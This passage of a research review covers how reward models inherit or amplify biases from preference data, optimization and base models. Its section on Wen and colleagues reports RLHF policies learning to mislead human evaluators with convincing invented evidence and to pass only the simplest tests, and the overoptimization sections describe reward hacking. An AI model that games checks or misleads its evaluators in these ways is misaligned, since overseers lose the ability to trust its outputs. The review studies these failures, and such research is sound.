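The method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how they differ, but in a form people can't read. To make the difference more readable, a sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild it from a set of 32 features, using only about four for each pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature than B, and a negative value means it has less.

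A language model then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.

The annotators' labels enter only in the last step, a separate regression for each feature:

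$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, included so that a feature doesn't look popular just because it makes answers longer. Movva and colleagues report each effect as the change in answer A's predicted win rate when A, rather than B, has the feature, with length held constant. Because they randomized the order of the answers, an effect of −31 points means that an answer with the feature wins about 35% of the time against an equally long one without it. This is a Bradley–Terry penalty of about 0.64.

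An audit of a preference dataset can discover both measurable and expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the ways the answers differ, and therefore the only features the labels could reward. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer annotators chose.

Designers can check which preferences a dataset can measure before they pay for any labels, by looking at how the paired answers differ. If no pair differs in some respect, the labels contain no information about it, and a reward model's behavior in that respect must come from something other than the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but they produced the answers differently. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, and these answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment asked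 one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or a small budget.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because preferences on those questions might depend mainly on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture.

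A reward model trained on the same data provides a baseline for how much of the labels the features explain. On AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 over five of the datasets and the reward model averaged 0.766. The average share of the reward model's improvement over guessing that the features recovered, calculated separately for each dataset, was 67%.

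The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The low HH-RLHF figure is surprising because Sharma and colleagues almost matched a large reward model on that dataset with 23 features. The difference probably comes from what the features measure. GPT-4 used the whole conversation to judge qualities such as relevance and truthfulness, which are close to overall judgments of the answer. The autoencoder received only the two answers. Movva and colleagues found that adding information about how the answers relate to the prompt improved prediction on HH-RLHF more than on most datasets.

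Even when the share is high, it measures only how well the features predict labels. We would need to test reward models' scores separately to learn whether the models use the same features to score answers.

Two other checks suggest that the features are meaningful. Some Community Alignment annotators had written explanations of their choices, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of them mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive ones. Three outside researchers rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful.

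### The same feature can win or lose

Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 10,000 pairs per dataset on the same features, so that they could measure each effect in the same way. Across datasets, annotators generally liked direct answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences varied, and some reversed. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasized harms helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM annotators disliked more than any other feature tested.

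The datasets conflicted most on unsafe requests. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, more than any other feature. On HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34.

These differences don't necessarily mean that the annotators had different values. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, annotators picked the more harmful of two answers, and the dataset marks the other as preferred. Those labels record judgments about harm, whereas LMArena voters write their own prompts and already want an answer. Developers often combine such datasets anyway. If a reward model's input doesn't reveal which dataset a comparison came from, the model has to average the conflicting preferences, as happened when Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

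### Relabelling a thousand votes

The refusal penalty let Movva and colleagues test whether a reward model had inherited a bias. They read the LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest. In these pairs, one answer refused a toxic request and the other often produced the unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Voters also preferred answers with sexual descriptions even after the researchers removed every pair in which either answer refused, so a dislike of refusals does not fully explain their choices.

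The researchers first trained a reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the original votes. It picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

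The experiment is enough to support the weak form of the claim for this bias. The labels strongly penalised refusals, and the reward model's accuracy was so far below chance that it must have favoured unsafe answers. Swapping a small share of the labels greatly reduced the problem, while the base model, prompts, answers and training method stayed the same. If the learning algorithm had created the bias, this change should not have made so much difference.

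The result does not show that the labels were the only source. Swapping a label removes an example against refusing and adds one in favor of it, so the added examples might also have masked a bias from the base model. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead would help separate these effects. The second reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, perhaps because many weaker examples of the same preference remained in the data.

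The decision to swap the labels also came from outside the data. A voter who asked for a sexual story and chose the answer that contained one may have correctly picked what they wanted. The label is wrong only by the standards of designers who want the model to refuse. Whether votes reflect what designers want matters beyond this experiment, because LMArena votes also affect how companies rank and tune released models.

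### A penalty for sustainability

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, a slightly larger effect than that of refusals on LMArena. Dislike of environmentalism seemed an unlikely explanation because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre, so Movva and colleagues looked at the conversations.

When one user wanted ideas for stylish clothes for a formal event, the rejected answer said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting an outfit or visiting a thrift shop. When a beginner wanted to build a website, the rejected answer started with the environmental impact of web hosting. Annotators probably rejected these answers because they didn't address the question. Such cases were common in the dataset because its answers came from a model prompted to express diverse values, whether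 or not those values were relevant.

Responses that mention sustainability do tend to lose in the dataset, and a reward model could lower its loss by learning this correlation. It might then penalize mentions of sustainability when a user asks how to reduce their household's emissions, even though the same annotators would probably have welcomed them there. This would be a learning gap, like rewarding padding because useful answers tend to be long. The annotators chose reasonably on the original prompts, but the reward model would be applying the pattern to prompts where it doesn't hold.

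Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty for emphasizing sustainability, because the penalty varied with annotators' politics and country. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each effect differs between individuals. If individual effects follow the bell curve their model assumes, about 10% of annotators favoured answers that emphasized sustainability. Some of the penalty may therefore reflect annotators' values, but we can't tell how much from the labels alone.

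A similar pattern in HH-RLHF is more likely to cause trouble. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. Annotators may have wanted an answer only when one was available, but a reward model could learn that admitting uncertainty is always bad.

### Compressing labels into written principles

Another way to audit a dataset is to look for a short set of rules that reproduces its labels. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to choose between answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. Given the original labels $p_o$, they look for the constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles with which a language model $M$ best reproduces them:

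$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

One method literally compresses a preference dataset into a constitution, a list of rules that people can read and edit. A language model proposes rules that would explain the choice in each individual pair, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm then groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model applies each remaining rule to the dataset, and each rule is scored by the number of labels it predicts correctly minus the number it gets wrong. The highest-scoring rules form the constitution.

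Findeis and colleagues first tested this on small datasets with known rules, including preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the original rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labeled by four people. With the original labels, the constitution did no better than asking the language model which answer was better. This is a weak test, because the model's own choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences.

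Reversing every label made the test harder. A constitution extracted from 65 reversed pairs let GPT-4o predict 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a constitution's success depends on the model that uses it as well as on the labels. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the compression loses information and that different constitutions can fit the same dataset, so a principle that predicts choices well may not be the reason for them.

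Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features from each. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering directly and with specifics, and missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. But they did slightly better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and many remained significant when both lists were in the same regression, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

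### A preference for typical text

Some preferences are harder to describe because they aren't tied to a particular topic or tone. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the finding as a tendency to favour the more likely of two answers even when both are equally correct. If so, a perfectly estimated reward would preserve this bias.

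The proposed consequence is mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing a few similar answers. To see how this could happen, suppose an answer's score is its usefulness $u$ plus a bonus of $a$ times the logarithm of its original probability $\pi_0$. The usual reweighting by $e^{kr}$ then gives

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)^{\,1+ka}\;e^{\,k\,u(y)}$$

Any positive $a$ makes likely answers more likely after training. Suppose a policy names the hero of a story Elias 80% of the time and Tomas 20%, and both names are equally good. Without the bonus, training leaves these rates unchanged. With an illustrative value of $a = 0.5$, annotators would prefer Elias to Tomas 67% of the time. Training at strength 1 would then raise the share of stories about Elias to 89%, and training at strength 5 would raise it to more than 99%. This can happen even if no annotator wants every story to have the same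 hero, because each annotator sees only one pair of stories.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews work in which models kept their diversity after training on example answers but lost it during preference optimization. Afterwards, for 40–79% of questions in the TruthfulQA test set, all the answers had the same meaning. This figure is a poor measure of harm because designers usually want one consistent answer to a factual question, but the same uniformity would be a serious problem in fiction.

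Factors other than annotators may also contribute. According to the same review, Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that training on examples can make a model's answers less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and dataset.

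*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless calls the collapse a problem of the data and "not purely algorithmic". It describes the remedy that Zhang and colleagues named their paper after. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This requires no new labels or further training.

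## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Audits can find tendencies in preference data, but they rarely have a correct answer to compare each label with. Some researchers solve this problem by choosing a true reward themselves and labelling every comparison according to it, which leaves no annotation gap. If a reward model trained on these labels rewards the wrong answers, or a policy gets worse at the true goal while its reward-model score keeps rising, the cause must be learning or optimization.

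### A reward model in place of annotators

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score of the policy's answers.

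The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Two simple curves fit the gold score well, where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, and $b$ determines how quickly the gains fade. By these formulas, best-of-N loses all its gains at twice the distance where its gold score peaks, and reinforcement learning loses them at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

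Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Selecting answers with a higher proxy score then still raises the average gold score, though only by half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

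More data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score, though training on the same data four times did not. Larger proxies were also less prone to overoptimization. A larger policy gained less because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

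Every label was correct by the gold model's standard, so annotator bias cannot explain the fall. This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, because the proxies rewarded answers that neither the gold model nor its labels favoured. However, the experiment measured only the total shortfall, not which features caused it.

### What newer experiments add

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one after repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the largest gain in gold score closely followed

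$$\text{largest gain}\approx a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

The formula assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $n$ draws is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, the labels can't lead a policy to anything better than the best of those answers. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\ln M$ fits almost as well, so the slow growth of the gains matters more than the exact formula.

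Retraining the reward model on fresh labels also helps less each time. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimization into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that overoptimization persists across RLHF, best-of-N and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

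In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy overoptimized it again within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust, so some of the first proxy's weakness may come from reducing a judgment to one number.

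### Correct choices for the wrong reason

A reward model can fail badly even if it predicts nearly every label. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used a known true reward to label about 52,000 comparisons of simulated robots' movements. They then trained one robot on the reward learned from these labels and another on the true reward.

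| Task | Learned reward's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model should have learned to favour a smaller absolute distance between spoon and mouth. Instead it learned to favour a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. The two measures agree while the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon toward the person's head and even behind it.

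In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the unsuccessful robot than for the successful one, so the failure came from the reward model and not from reinforcement learning. The labels contained almost no examples of putting the spoon behind someone's head, and they didn't favour it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion.

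Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speed, the reaching robot improved drastically, but test accuracy rose only slightly. Language models encode far more information about the world than these small networks did, which may help them learn the right feature, but their test accuracy can be misleading too.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a related failure when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had not changed the model's confidence or accuracy.

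They also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The optimized policy writes different answers, which the test doesn't cover. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

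### The same labels, different reward models

If labels determined a reward model's scores, reward models trained on the same labels should agree about new answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with human labels in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. There was no known right answer, but because the comparisons were the same, differences in the data could not explain any disagreement.

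Reward models from different pretraining runs were almost equally accurate on test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of the models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. The preference labels had left many of the scores undetermined, and optimization led to answers on which the models' scores differed.

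With best-of-N, summaries chosen by the average score of five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85% for a single reward model. However, averaging removes only the errors that the reward models don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as more reward models are averaged, the policy converges on whatever bias they share.

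Lists were one such shared bias. They appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data, so an answer with a list beat one without about as often as it lost. Yet after reinforcement learning on the averaged reward, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Eisenstein and colleagues treat this as an error of the reward models, and it probably is, but annotators could have had a slight preference for lists that was lost in rounding. At an optimization strength of 20, a score bonus of 0.12 would raise the share of lists from 8% to 50%, and annotators with that preference would choose the list only 53% of the time. Annotators may also have liked lists more than the counts suggest, if the answers with lists were worse in other ways.

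Length is a clearer case of amplification. Annotators preferred slightly longer summaries, and reinforcement learning doubled the length of the policy's summaries. The labels also showed a slight preference for copying, and reinforcement learning doubled the length of the longest sequence of text that the summaries shared with the source.

### Planting a bias in the labels

Researchers can also add a known bias to the labels and see how much of it a reward model learns. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in format and always marked the formatted one as preferred. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 other pairs for each format that also differed only in format.

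| Planted pairs, relative to the rest of the data | Bold answer scores higher | List scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

At most about 500 planted pairs, 0.7% of the total, were enough to create a strong bias. The formatted answer won in all of these pairs and no other pair contained the format, so the labels favoured it every time it made a difference. The reward models favoured it less consistently, so they inherited the bias rather than amplifying it. Because the planted labels were the only thing that changed, this is strong support for the weak form of the claim. An audit that counted lists across the whole dataset would have found a difference of less than one percentage point between chosen and rejected answers.

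The first row of the table is harder to explain as a bias inherited from the training data, because no training answer contained bold text. The reward model still scored the bold answer higher in 57.5% of the 200 pairs. This is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it is weak evidence of a bias from another source, such as the base model.

Amplification occurred in the next stage, when the researchers used the reward models to train policies. Their starting language model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training it with DPO increased both, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data with no planted pairs. With a different starting model and a reward model biased toward both formats, methods that kept generating and scoring new answers increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did.

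### How closely synthetic labels resemble human ones

A gold model labels much more consistently than a person. It gives every answer a single score, so its choices can't form cycles, and its labels aren't affected by mood, hidden context or misunderstood instructions. They may therefore make learning from human preferences look easier than it is. The gold and proxy models in Gao and colleagues' experiment also belonged to the same GPT-3 family and may have shared errors. If InstructGPT's reward model, used as the gold model, had learned from its annotators to reward padding, a proxy that rewarded padding would have counted as correct.

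In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues added random mistakes by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold ranking. The gains still followed roughly the same curve, even though 33.6% is about twice the error rate that would explain how often annotators agreed in OpenAI's summarization project. But the errors were independent, so they did not include mistakes that most annotators share, such as trusting a confident tone. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

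The choice of labels may also affect which remedies appear to work. Coste and others used synthetic labels and concluded that averaging reward models is an effective remedy for overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues contrast this earlier work with their own results using human labels, in which the shared biases remained.

AI judges that label data in place of people have preferences of their own. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found bold text in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones in a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the rates were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two datasets contain different answers, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-4 favours bold text more strongly than human voters do.

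Experiments with gold labels show that a reward model can be flawed even when its training labels are correct, but they don't measure how large the learning gap is with human labels.

### Approval without correctness

Measuring the annotation gap requires tasks with a known right answer that the people judging don't know. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used programming problems and questions about long passages. They tracked whether each output was correct, whether people approved of it and what reward it received in training.

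For the questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar answers. Training on programming used no learned reward model. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

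The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
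| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three, but approval rose because new evaluators made the same kind of mistake that the training reward encouraged. If the policies had exploited only errors that were specific to the reward model, people would have noticed and approval would not have risen. The wrong answers had become more persuasive, with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and the wrong programs had become harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness rose and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training.

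The design separates the annotation gap from the learning gap well, but the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models did not receive the passages, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut off.

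They reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer language model, full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet correctness still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer, but it doesn't fully explain why the original policy got worse.

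The human results are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers after a policy is rewarded for sounding convincing. But they only weakly support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a reward model that isn't given the passage can't reward accuracy even if its annotators did. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is still unclear whether approval would rise faster than correctness in the corrected version.

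## Experiments that keep the data and change the base model

If a reward model's biases came only from its preference data, two reward models trained the same way on the same comparisons should have the same biases, even if they started from different language models. Researchers can test this by changing only the base model. They don't need to know which answers are right, because if the two reward models rank the same answers differently, at least one of the rankings was not determined by the labels.

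### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models using a method now called exhaustive token search. Each reward model scored every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for reward models based on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3. Scoring them all gives a complete ranking, so the search can't miss the highest-scoring token.

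The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE", with "wonder" and "hope" also near the top. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" high on the list. The lowest scores differed even more, going mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

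Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mostly in rejected answers, such as hateful ones. If so, the reward models learned a real correlation in the labels but applied it where no annotator would have wanted it. The same could happen with the penalty for mentioning sustainability.

The "love" and "freedom" pair suggests that the base model matters, but the results across all ten models are harder to interpret. By itself, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. When Christian and colleagues also included developer, size and RewardBench rank, RewardBench rank explained nearly everything and the base model's effect was no longer clearly significant (*p* < 0.10). Base model, size and RewardBench rank also overlap. Three of the four Gemma-based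 models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while all six Llama-based models had 8 billion or fewer and ranked tenth or lower.

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. In about half of the models, this remained true for the "greatest thing" prompt after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. They suggest that the reward models may have inherited this preference from their base models, which learned to predict common words. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes a similar preference for typical text to annotators. Both explanations could be right, and token rankings alone can't separate them.

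### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by mostly the same team, tested whether "love" and "freedom" were part of a wider pattern. Psychologists use "agency" for concerns about individual goals and achievement, and "communion" for concerns about relationships. The researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for agency (such as "success" and "capability") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships").

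They gave the same ten reward models 54 prompts. Half asked for the best or greatest thing in various wordings, and half asked for the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed.

The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The paper calls this a medium effect, though the usual convention puts it between small (0.2) and medium (0.5). If the rankings in both groups followed bell curves, a random ranking from the group that favours a category would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

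The ten highest-scoring tokens of Llama-based models included, on average, 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models score agency above communion. For Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

The reversal on negative prompts makes it less likely that a reward model simply favours certain words whatever the question. But in a second set of lists, covering five moral concepts, only words about care reversed as expected. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did for both positive and negative prompts, which looks more like a bias towards the words themselves than a positive rating of authority.

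### Turning two language models into a reward

A reward model starts as a language model, so the researchers looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer each prompt with each of 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. Llama ranked agency words higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. The results held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions trained only to predict text, so the difference existed before either company tuned its model on instructions or preferences.

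The comparison can also be written as a reward. The best achievable policy in RLHF reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. Working backwards, for almost any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ there is an implicit reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking of answers. Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 50% of the time and "Freedom" 5%, while Llama answers "Love" 10% of the time and "Freedom" 50%. With $\beta=1$ and $c(x)=0$, the implicit reward from Gemma to Llama is 2.3 for "Freedom" and −1.6 for "Love".

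This formula has a practical problem with rare tokens. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would get a reward of 13.8, far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiply each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\text{weighted score}=\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)+\pi_2(y\mid x)}{2}\,\ln\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

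"Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the junk token 0.000007. The weighted score ranks the differences that a user could notice, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. To test the score, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted score recovered those words at least as well as any alternative they tried.

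When they applied it to the original Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. They then compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. This part of the analysis used only the "greatest thing ever" prompt, so it is evidence about these two words more than about agency and communion in general.

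### Identical labels, different starting points

The public reward models differed in more than their base models, and a similar tilt in the base models doesn't prove that they caused the reward models' tilt. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* therefore includes a controlled experiment. The researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same comparisons, the standard Bradley–Terry loss and identical settings. They used two datasets that don't overlap, Skywork (about 77,000 pairs) and Unified Feedback (from which they drew sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs). They saved each reward model every 1,000 steps and ranked the agency and communion words again.

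With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, and the labels seemed to move both toward a common middle. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The gap narrowed over about the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, then stabilized without closing. At 16 comparisons per step, 4,000 steps is less than one pass through the data, so a second pass made little further difference.

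More comparisons helped, and their source dataset mattered little. The table also includes a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and public reward models that another team trained on much more data.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, but tends to shrink with more data |
| Gemma and Llama | 106,000 | Largely closed |
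| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
| Gemma and Llama, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Large |

The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and on the Skywork data its preference did not weaken during training. So 100,000 pairs is not always enough to remove a base model's influence.

The last row is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and could also preserve its biases. The same developer trained the "love" and "freedom" pair, so those two models may exaggerate the base model's effect under ordinary training.

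Even so, the experiment contradicts the strong form of the claim. The reward models were trained on the same comparisons with the same settings, yet they differed in the direction that their base models' word probabilities would predict. The experiment does not show which reward model was further from the labels, because nobody measured how the annotators felt about agency and communion.

### Could the result be an artefact?

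Chance could account for part of any one gap between a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model, since the paper reports a single trained model for each combination of base model and data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same data. The variance in their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2, and the models did not differ merely by a constant. But chance is a poor explanation for a gap that has the same direction across two datasets, several amounts of data and ten public reward models.

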